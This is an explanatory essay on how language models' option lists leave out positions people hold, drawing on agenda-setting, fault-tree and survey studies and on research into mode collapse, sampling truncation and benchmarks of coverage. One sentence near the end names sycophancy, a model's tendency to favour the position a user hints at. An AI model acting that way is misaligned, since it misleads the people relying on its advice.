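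Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied votes of this kind, in which a group eliminates options by choosing between sets of them. They came to the subject through their own flying club, which had to decide what aircraft to own. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those that remained, and the club was to choose by majority vote at one meeting. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda. In their theory, each member follows one of several decision rules with some probability. They then ran experiments with voting committees and concluded that the club's decision could not have been an accident. Within a range of circumstances, the agenda influenced what a committee chose.

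Plott and Levine thought that their principles needed improvement, and they didn't know how widely they applied. One reason for doubt was that the experiments had severely restricted conversation among members, who might otherwise have shared information and resisted the agenda's influence. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes a follow-up that encouraged discussion, and the agenda still had an influence.

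In these experiments every option was available at the start, so any harm came from how the group chose. A generator also eliminates options early, but the person choosing doesn't see it happen, whereas the flying club's members could have objected to their agenda.

### Whether something better is missing

A limited choice does no harm if the list includes the best option, and it often does. In the flood example, a councillor who most wants higher defences will find them on nearly every list, but one who most wants buy-outs will find them on only about one list in three. In general, a generator that favours common answers serves people with common wishes well, and the selection loss falls on everyone else.

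A narrow set of options can also leave everyone worse off at once. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, three voters have different ideal levels of spending. When the old bridge is bad enough, they approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred something cheaper. The study that added compromises and reframed alternatives to moral dilemmas provides an empirical parallel. However, its dilemmas began with only two options, and a list of six would presumably leave out the majority's favourite less often.

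Asking for a second list is the easiest remedy. Going from four independent draws to eight raises the chance of seeing a buy-out from 34 to 57 percent, and the chance of seeing "take no action" from 4 to 8 percent. A model with its first list in context will usually do better than this. But a second list does little for very rare positions, and a council that is content with its first list has no reason to ask for another.

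### Noticing that something is missing

The best-known evidence on this point comes from a study of fault trees for cars that won't start. A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each type of cause. Engineers use them to estimate risks in complex systems, including nuclear plants. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

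In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment in which one group of students saw a tree with six types of cause for car failure: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". Each student estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed, so they had to count those causes under "all other problems". The researchers also gave the task to garage mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average.

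Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems" and 39 percent to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Removing those three branches should therefore have raised "all other problems" to 46.8 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. The students who saw the shortened tree spread most of the difference over the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

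| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other" should have been | "All other" was | Part of the missing share that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The 26 students in the second row saw a tree with no battery branch. A flat battery is about the first thing anyone thinks of when a car won't start, yet they still left out most of the missing share. They couldn't have assumed the tree was complete, because the instructions told everyone that the categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. A chatbot gives readers the same warning when it says its list "may not be exhaustive".

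Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the last column suggests that experience helped. The mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing share to where it belonged, compared with 16 percent for students working with the same branches removed. The groups were small, though, and even the mechanics missed more than half of it.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it was split into two. The full tree had more branches for the missing causes, so the benchmark of 46.8 percent may be too high. Part of the gap could then come from people giving too much weight to what the full tree showed them. This makes the size of the effect uncertain, but either way people's estimates depended on the diagram. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail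 to start at all.

Estimating causes differs from choosing a plan. The students had to divide 100 failures among the branches, which forced them to put a number on what was missing. A council that reads a list of flood plans never has to do this, so it may think even less about what is missing. But a council knows its own town and has weeks to decide, while the students spent a few minutes thinking about other people's cars.

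Knowledge also helped in a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment (2000)*. People who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

The same work complicates the popular remedy of making people think of further causes before they judge. People who had to produce only a few causes assigned more to "all other problems" than people who had to produce many. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and people took the difficulty as a sign that few others existed. This applied mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. A chair who wants councillors to question a list might therefore do better to ask each of them for two more ideas than for ten, though ten would suit the engineers, who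 know the subject better.

The remedy depends on why people neglect missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out three possible explanations. The first is *availability*, meaning that causes nobody has named don't come to mind. If that is the reason, a council needs prompts and outside ideas. The second is *ambiguity* about what belongs under which heading, which clearer headings would reduce. The third is *credibility*, or how far people trust the tree as presented. This is the most worrying for lists written by AI, because a fluent and well-organised answer looks complete.

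Confidence is a poor guide to whether a list is complete. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time. A second group first had a 20-minute lecture on probability and how to state such odds. They did somewhat better, but when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were still right only 83 percent of the time. A short training course on the limits of AI lists would probably also reduce misplaced certainty only modestly.

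### Adding what is missing

An overseer who already has a different answer in mind doesn't need to detect a gap, only to put that answer forward when the list omits it. Surveys can test directly whether people do this by comparing open questions, which people answer in their own words, with closed questions, which give them a list.

Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* describes a poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most in their choice. Some voters heard a list of five issues, and others answered in their own words. The economy was on the list, and 58 percent of voters who heard the list chose it, compared with 35 percent of those who heard no list. Voters who heard the list could still give an answer that wasn't on it, but only 8 percent did, compared with 43 percent of the other group. If the two groups were otherwise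 alike, about four in five of the people who would have given an unlisted answer chose a listed one instead.

Some respondents may have done so for good reasons. In the autumn of 2008, a voter thinking about a single local issue could hear the word "economy" and realise that it had mattered more. Others may have had a different answer and picked the nearest thing on the list to be cooperative. The percentages can't separate the two groups. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) explains why this difficulty is so common. Researchers have no true value to check an opinion against, so experiments with two versions of a question can usually show only that the wording matters, not which version is better.

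Pew's result still shows that people will choose from a list even when it omits the answer they would have given themselves. In the closed version, 92 percent of voters chose a listed answer. A survey organisation that saw only this figure might conclude that the list covered nearly everyone, but the open version shows that it fell far short of that. Similarly, a company can't assume that its AI offers users what they want just because they rarely type their own answer.

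How broadly an item is worded also affects whether people find their own view in it. In January 2002, Pew asked whether it was more important for President Bush to focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52 percent said domestic policy while 34 percent said foreign policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", 52 percent chose the war on terrorism and 33 percent chose domestic policy, even though the war on terrorism was arguably part of foreign policy. Likewise, a list that offers "non-structural measures" could technically include buy-outs while few councillors think of them.

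A "none of these" button is easier to use than a write-in box, since people don't have to think of an alternative. But it detects only very bad lists. Suppose the council from before, which would ideally spend 5 and has a fallback of 1, is shown 7, 8 and 9. It would much prefer 5, but it won't press the button, because 7 is better than 1. People reject a whole list only if every item is worse than what they would otherwise get. The button is more useful if pressing it produces a new list, since people then lose only a little time by refusing. Pressing it then means "I think you could do better" rather than "these are all unacceptable", and people will press it for that reason only if they suspect that a better option is missing.

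People may also leave a list alone because adding to it is work. In the flood example, a buy-out is worth 10 to the overseer and higher defences are worth 6. If preparing a buy-out proposal takes more than 4 points' worth of effort, accepting the defences is the rational choice. Romer and Rosenthal describe something similar in politics, where drafting a new proposal can take so much work that whoever has already drafted one has a near-monopoly.

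Working out the details of an alternative is the one part of repair that AI makes easier. Once somebody suggests buy-outs, a language model can draft the proposal in a minute, with a budget and a timetable. This work is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for Oregon's voters, and most of the remaining difficulty is in thinking of the alternative and being willing to raise it.

### What people leave out on their own

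An AI's narrow list should be compared with the list people would draw up themselves, not with one from an overseer who thinks of everything. People's own lists can be narrow too. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They had trouble imagining floods worse than the ones they remembered, and they seemed to treat the most recent floods as the upper limit on losses worth worrying about. A council that drew up its own list of plans might prepare well for a flood like the last one but leave out plans for a worse one.

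Slovic and colleagues list ways in which experts, too, have overlooked routes to disaster, and one of them concerns flood defences. Dams and levees give people a false sense of security and encourage building on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can rise. A language model that mentioned this to people who favour a flood wall would widen the discussion, even if it left out the residents' vote.

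Survey researchers use lists to help people remember. Kalton and Schuman describe *aided recall*, in which an interviewer shows people, for example, a list of newspapers and asks which ones they looked at. Such aids increase the amount of activity that people report, though some of the increase may be error, because people also report things that happened before the period in question. A list can therefore remind people of things they know but would otherwise not have mentioned.

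A small experiment suggests that AI can have a similar effect on how people reason. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people how a company should respond to a product defect it had not fully disclosed to customers. Ten could not use AI, ten could if they wished, and nine had to. Three coders counted the distinct perspectives in each answer, such as those of customers, employees or regulators, without knowing which group it came from. People who had to use AI mentioned 2.30 perspectives on average, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. Few of those who could choose seem to have used it. Of the seven who answered a question about this, only one reported using AI.

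The gain did not clearly extend to arguments against the person's own view. People who had to use AI gave 1.96 counterarguments on average and those who could not gave 1.47, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The extra perspectives did not change the outcome either, since most people in every group favoured telling the customers. Choi had picked a dilemma on which people were likely to agree, so the study was unlikely to find a change.

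The study was a pilot, and Choi recruited the three groups separately, so they may have differed from the start. Participants also wrote their own answers instead of choosing from an AI's list, so the study is at best indirect evidence about people who do choose from one. The coders counted what people wrote, and someone who has just read a chatbot's remarks about regulators may repeat them without having thought much about regulators. Even so, the result fits the idea that one person working alone considers very little, and that almost any outside prompt adds something.

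A language model can give each person more perspectives while leaving the group with fewer. Suppose five councillors would each think of two flood plans unaided, and together they would cover all five positions in the flood example. If a model then gives everyone the same three, each councillor has three options instead of two, but the council as a whole has gone from five to three. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this, since the models' answers covered much less of what people had said than answers from a second group of people did.

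If council members write down their own ideas before reading the model's list, the council can keep the two missing positions as well as whatever the model adds. Pew has found that when a closed question comes before an open one on the same topic, people are much more likely to mention what the closed question raised. Councillors who read the list first will likewise tend to suggest more walls, even when they are free to suggest anything else.

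## Why language models leave positions out

In the flood example, a residents' vote has a probability of 0.04 per draw, so it rarely reaches the council's list. Real models give many sensible answers probabilities this low or lower. Sometimes this is because few people have written in favour of an idea. But several steps in training and running language models also lower the probability of uncommon answers, and one of them can reduce it to zero.

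### Favourite answers

Models favour a few answers even when none is better than the others. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80 percent of the time when asked for a random weekday, and that four cities make up 75 percent of Gemma-3's answers when it names cities.

With flood plans, nobody has a complete list of good answers, so it is hard to tell whether a model can't produce a missing plan or just prefers others. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, avoided this problem by using puzzles whose solutions they knew. In one type, the model must match five entities with five values, subject to a list of exclusions, and two, four or six matchings are correct. They gave each puzzle to six open-weight models 32 times, with a note that any correct solution would do. On puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent solution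 made up between 54 and 73 percent of correct answers, compared with the roughly 26 percent expected if the models chose evenly.

The models could still produce the other solutions. In the three models Hou and Tang studied most closely, the least favoured of six solutions came up in only 4 to 10 percent of answers. But when added facts ruled out every other solution, the same models found it at least 95 percent of the time. The added facts also make the puzzle easier, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the result fits what a council would see if a model never proposed buy-outs but wrote a good plan for them once somebody mentioned them.

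Switching to another model has limited benefit because models often share favourites. Any two of the six models had the same favourite on 63 to 91 percent of these puzzles, compared with about 30 percent if one of them had chosen at random.

Hou and Tang could often predict the models' favourite solution by imagining a simple search that starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values left, tries those values in the order the prompt lists them, and stops at the first complete solution. When they reversed the order of the values in the prompt, along with the matching exclusions, the newly predicted solution's share rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Hou and Tang don't claim that the models carry out such a search internally. No single rule fits every task. On calendar problems, the models favoured the earliest possible time, and shuffling the prompt did not make their answers more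 varied. The order in which a council lists its sites or constraints may affect which plan it gets.

### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Annotators who compare answers seem to like text that reads as familiar, and training on their choices passes this preference on to the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it *typicality bias*. In a simpler notation than theirs, an answer $y$ to a given prompt gets the score

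$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here $u(y)$ is how good answer $y$ really is, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the *base model* (the model before post-training) assigns to it. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. They compared 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model also tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

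Training then turns this preference into a narrower range of answers. When developers adjust the model to earn high scores, they subtract a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model. The best model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)^{\gamma} \cdot e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

where the power $\gamma$ is $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Among equally good answers, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, and only the power $\gamma$ changes their relative probabilities. Raising probabilities to the power $\gamma$ has the same effect as a temperature of $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, for example, the effect is that of a temperature of 0.5, which cuts the residents' vote in the flood example from 0.04 to 0.004, although no annotator thought it a worse idea.

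An uncommon answer can still keep its original odds against a common one if people think it is better by $\alpha$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the common answer originally was. The rarer the answer, the better people have to think it is.

The evidence for typicality bias has some gaps. Two equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and familiar wording may be easier to read, so part of the estimated $\alpha$ could reflect real quality. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality per token, while the formula concerns whole answers, so 0.57 can't be used in it directly. Typical text also isn't the same as a typical position. An annotator might prefer a plainly worded case for a residents' vote to a strangely worded one for a flood wall.

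Reward models may add to the problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward model scores tracked the average human rating less well for answers that people found about equally good and for answers they disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues argue that training then overvalues one of several answers that people like equally.

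However, a model's writing can change without a similar change in how it judges writing. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it judges other texts. A model that has become less likely to propose a residents' vote may therefore rate the idea no lower than before when a councillor raises it.

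### Cutting off unlikely words

An unlikely answer can still come up, but many systems remove the least likely tokens before each draw. *Top-k sampling* keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both reduce the chance of picking an absurd word, which can turn the rest of the answer into nonsense.

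Suppose that the first word of each flood plan determines its position. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only the three most likely first words, because their probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 add up to more than 0.9. The residents' vote and "take no action" then have zero probability, so a council would never see either, however many times it asked.

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rules exclude words that people use. They ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles through five open models and checked whether the rules would have allowed each token the writer chose. At $k = 10$, the rule excluded 18 percent of the writers' tokens. At $k = 50$ or $p = 0.9$, the figure was about 8 percent. The writer's token usually ranked first or second in the model's predictions, but its average rank was between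 50 and 155 because people occasionally choose a word far down the list. The rules excluded content words more often than grammatical ones such as "the" or "of".

The share of human choices that gets excluded depends on the rule. Some rules set a minimum probability for each token, so they keep more tokens when many are plausible and fewer when one is obvious. Across the five models, nucleus sampling at 0.9 excluded 8.8 percent of human choices, while two rules with a minimum probability excluded 4.2 and 5.3 percent. In the flood example, a minimum of 0.03 would keep the residents' vote but still exclude "take no action".

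These are losses of words, and it is hard to say how many positions disappear with them. A position disappears only if the rule blocks every way of expressing it. A council doesn't need one exact sentence, and a model that can't begin with "Ballot" may still begin with "Ask the residents". If each token in a 20-token sentence had an independent 8 percent chance of exclusion, a model could reproduce only about 19 percent of human sentences word for word, although actual exclusions are not independent. The five models are also small and fairly old, and a newer model may rank people's word choices differently.

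### Describing a spread without producing it

Looser cut-offs wouldn't help much if one answer already had nearly all the probability. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found this kind of concentration in very simple tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked it 200 times, in separate conversations, to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal chances. It gave the same number in 94.3 percent of calls. When they asked for one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time, it always gave the more likely one. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

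Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some tasks the model favoured one option so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum was 2. The model was much better at writing out the requested distribution than at sampling from it. Jang and colleagues measured errors by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Repeated single draws had an average distance of 0.52 from the requested distribution, compared with 0.03 when the model wrote out the probabilities in a single answer.

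That contrast is a little unfair, because the prompt had stated the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. Opinion surveys were a harder test. The researchers gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and had it answer 100 survey questions as each of them. In a smaller set of calls, each repeated 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the pairings of person and question. The pooled answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the model directly how the public would divide reduced this to 0.22, which is still a sizeable error.

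Jang and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow users' requests. The table gives the distance from the requested distribution, averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either, but tuning made every one of them worse. According to its developer's public description, the Mistral model learned from example answers, not from people's comparisons of answers, so the bias in comparisons that the typicality account relies on can't explain its decline. In another family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code did not cause a similar decline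 in Qwen2.5.

Repeatedly asking a model for one flood plan is therefore one of the weakest ways for a council to use it. The council would learn more by asking once how opinion among engineers and residents is divided on flood protection. Zhang and colleagues turned this approach into a prompting method called *verbalized sampling*.

### How people and models move through options

Most people ask for several options in one answer, and each option then affects the ones that follow. According to earlier work, people usually think of their best options first and their most idiosyncratic ones last. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* (Dracheva and Phillips, 2024) builds on that work by comparing the order in which people and models came up with options for open-ended decisions. People moved fairly steadily from one group of similar ideas to the next, while GPT-3 often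 went back to groups it had already visited. GPT-4 returned to earlier groups less often than people did and spent less time on each group.

So a longer list from GPT-3 would often add similar items, whereas GPT-4 would tend to switch to a different kind of item. But a model can switch quickly and still make only small changes in meaning. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with three more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. People made larger jumps in meaning from one item to the next than any of the models did, and people's items were more widely spread overall.

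*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports parallels between how language models and people search. One is that a model's internal patterns differ depending on whether it stays near an idea or looks for new ones. The models tested were small, and it isn't clear whether larger ones behave the same way.

People's most unusual ideas come late, so a group that stops after three suggestions misses most of them. Asking a model for something different can broaden its coverage considerably. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, four models that were asked only for a different solution had covered 56 to 75 percent of the possible solutions by their second answer.

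### The dispute over convergence

The best-known evidence that models converge on the same answers comes from Jiang and colleagues. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. They then compared every pair of answers using software that gives very similar texts a score near 1. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a social media page. A plot of the answers to "Write a metaphor about time" showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

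Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores mean little without a suitable comparison. The original paper compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated prompts, which are typically about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

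Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, 20 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, and when an algorithm grouped them by similarity, 32 percent did. So two answers can score above 0.8 without saying the same thing. But in the original study 61 percent of the pairs passed 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. This is about two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some convergence remains after the correction.

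The two papers disagree less than this suggests, at least in one version of *Artificial Hivemind*. That version describes unrelated prompts as only a reference for the scale and says that the two groups of metaphors are visible in a two-dimensional plot. The passages that Schaeffer and colleagues quote make stronger claims.

Neither paper compares model answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that volunteers had written for an existing dataset with answers from 23 open-weight models to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Both studies used the same similarity software, though on different prompts.

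| Pair of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The fairest comparison is between different people and different models, and the gap there is 0.09. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were roughly four times as long, which may have made the models look more alike. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the cause of similarity within a single model, but did not check this for different models. The models in all three studies also mostly used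 nucleus sampling at 0.9, and that cut-off probably accounts for some of the similarity.

These results are evidence of moderate convergence, and they fit the coverage gap that Yang and colleagues found between models and people. But learning how many positions a council would miss requires counting ideas, because similarity scores don't measure that.

### Time as a river

For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model note what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. A river also appeared in 90.2 percent of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models. Time is an extreme case because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so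 the models may be reflecting human habits.

To summarise the spread, Schaeffer and colleagues used the *effective number* of ideas. If $q_i$ is the share of idea $i$, it is

$$N = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big)$$

Five equally common ideas have an effective number of 5. The five flood positions are far from equally common, so their effective number is only 2.9. The time metaphors had an effective number of 6.23, which seems quite varied given how many of them compared time to a river.

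Five of the 15 models produced all 132 answers that offered a list of metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used a river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Of the 37 comparisons in the full set, 26 never appeared in a single-metaphor answer.

How someone asks for options may therefore matter more than how many times they ask. Someone who drew four single-metaphor answers at random from this collection would get four river metaphors about half the time, while a list from one of the five models could offer several alternatives. A tester who pools lists with single answers may also overestimate the variety available to users who get one answer. The study doesn't show whether the other ten models would write equally varied lists, because the prompt asked for only one metaphor.

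Jiang and colleagues had found that a different sampling rule, min-p, left most of the similarity in place, and had suggested that at least part of the remedy lay in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety. They also tested whether rewording the prompt would help, comparing the plain request with five alternatives for all 12 topics and 15 models. In one alternative, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling images. In another, they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

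All five alternatives made the answers more varied by most measures of similarity, but the count of ideas showed a weaker effect. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also roughly doubled, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. A council that asks for "original" flood plans might likewise see fewer plain flood walls without seeing many more kinds of plan.

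### Too much variety, and several views in one answer

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how varied models' and people's answers are. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar the answers are on average. They then divided the model's figure by the figure for people, so a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

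Fine-tuning the models on people's answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this has to happen if the training goes well enough. With $C(p)$ for the chance of a match among people and $C(q)$ for the chance in the model,

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The term on the right measures how badly the model predicts people's answers. It shrinks to zero as the predictions become perfect, so language models are not inherently narrow.

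This would help the council less than it seems. Developers would need many real answers to questions like the council's. The right amount of variety also doesn't guarantee the right positions. A model that gave buy-outs a probability of 0.60 and higher defences 0.10 would have the same chance of a match as the model in the flood example. If only 4 percent of people propose a residents' vote, even a model that imitates them perfectly will omit it from about 85 percent of lists made from four independent draws.

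An older objection is that trained models combine views rather than lose them. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat model's answers resembled each other more, but they were about ten times as long and much more often presented both sides. On a second, open-ended set of questions, GPT-4 judged most of the content that the chat model left out to be of little use.

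This was a reasonable reading of those models. But the comparison used only five base-model answers for each chat answer, so it would rarely have detected the loss of an idea that the small base model seldom produced. Combining views in one answer also helps people who want to understand an issue more than people who have to choose between options. A long answer that discusses both walls and buy-outs informs the council, but somebody still has to separate the two into plans that the council can adopt before it has a set of options.

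### Rare positions and kinds of position

Mechanisms that respond only to probability make all rare positions rarer, whatever they propose. If training raises every probability to a power $\gamma$, as in the typicality formula for equally good answers, then the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $p'$ satisfy

$$\log \frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \gamma \log \frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

Two positions that were equally common before training stay equally common, and no position overtakes another. If one becomes less common than the other, its content, quality or wording must have put it at a disadvantage.

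Sharpening could explain why post-training favoured renewable energy over socio-political approaches in the climate study by Peter and colleagues. If base models already mentioned renewable energy more often, sharpening alone would have widened the gap. Comparing topics that were equally common in the base models would show whether training also favoured one kind of solution regardless of how common it was.

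| Mechanism | Which positions lose | What more draws achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Those that read as less familiar | A little, since rare positions keep some chance |
| Truncation | Those that need an excluded word | Nothing, if every wording is blocked |
| Failure to sample | Nearly everything except the favourite | Very little |
| Search order | Those that a search would reach late | Little, unless the prompt's order changes |

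Search order singles out particular positions most clearly, because the puzzle solutions that lost were no less correct or familiar than the favourites. Annotators' opinions can also single out a position. If annotators dislike the idea of a residents' vote, that option scores lower, however common it is. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user, favours whatever position the user has hinted at. Truncation is an intermediate case. It removes words because they are improbable, but it affects content words most, so a plan that depends on an unusual technical term may be left out more often than one that anybody could describe in everyday language.

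Even a mechanism that ignores content can produce coverage bias, because positions that are rare in a model's training text may be common among people. Suppose engineers publish thousands of pages about flood walls, while tenants in the flooded district discuss moving out mostly among themselves and never in writing. Sharpening then makes moving out even less likely to appear among the options the model generates, however many tenants want it.

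## Testing option sets against the positions people hold

If tenants in the flooded district rarely write about moving out, studying only the model won't reveal that their view is missing from its lists. Someone has to ask the tenants and the rest of the city what they want, then check the lists against the answers.

### The procedure

A full test has six steps:

1. Ask a varied sample of people what the city should do. They answer in their own words, before they have seen anything the generator wrote.
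2. Group the answers into positions, which form the reference set.
3. Generate many option sets with the prompt, model and settings that the council will use in practice.
4. Match each option to a position in the reference set, or mark it as matching none.
5. Calculate the coverage and validity of each list and the inclusion rate of each position.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with people in place of the generator. If a list has four options, draw four answers at a time from people whose answers did not help to build the reference set.

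The sixth step is easy to skip, but a coverage score is hard to interpret without it. In the table below, whose numbers are invented, the second column shows how the residents' wishes divide, and the last column repeats the model's inclusion rates from the flood example.

| Position | Share of residents | Inclusion rate, four residents | Inclusion rate, model's list of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
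| Tighten building rules | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Buy out homes | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Hold a residents' vote | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Take no action | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Average coverage | | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Four residents picked at random cover 56 percent of the positions on average, so the model's 44 percent is a little under four-fifths of their coverage. The difference is much larger for some positions. Four residents would bring up a vote about half the time, but the model lists a vote as an option only about one time in seven.

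### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In OvertonBench, the people who hold each view do the fourth step, matching. The benchmark is named after the *Overton window*, the range of views considered acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. Fifteen of the questions were about political issues such as tariffs, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft.

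For each question, participants wrote a short answer. They read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each one represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten statements by other people, choosing agree, disagree or neutral. An algorithm adapted from Polis, a tool for large public consultations, grouped people who voted alike. A group counts as covered if its members rate the model's answer at least 4 on average.

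Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' scores ran from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, with a mean of 0.39. Only Gemma 3 differed from the average by more than chance would explain. The score rose to 0.69 when a group was counted as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied it. Someone who read all eight answers would therefore still have missed nearly a third of the groups' views.

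Weighting groups by size gives a mean of 0.48. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. So the models did not simply serve the largest group. Part of the explanation may be statistical, since a one-person group counts as satisfied if that person gives a 4, while a group of forty has to average 4.

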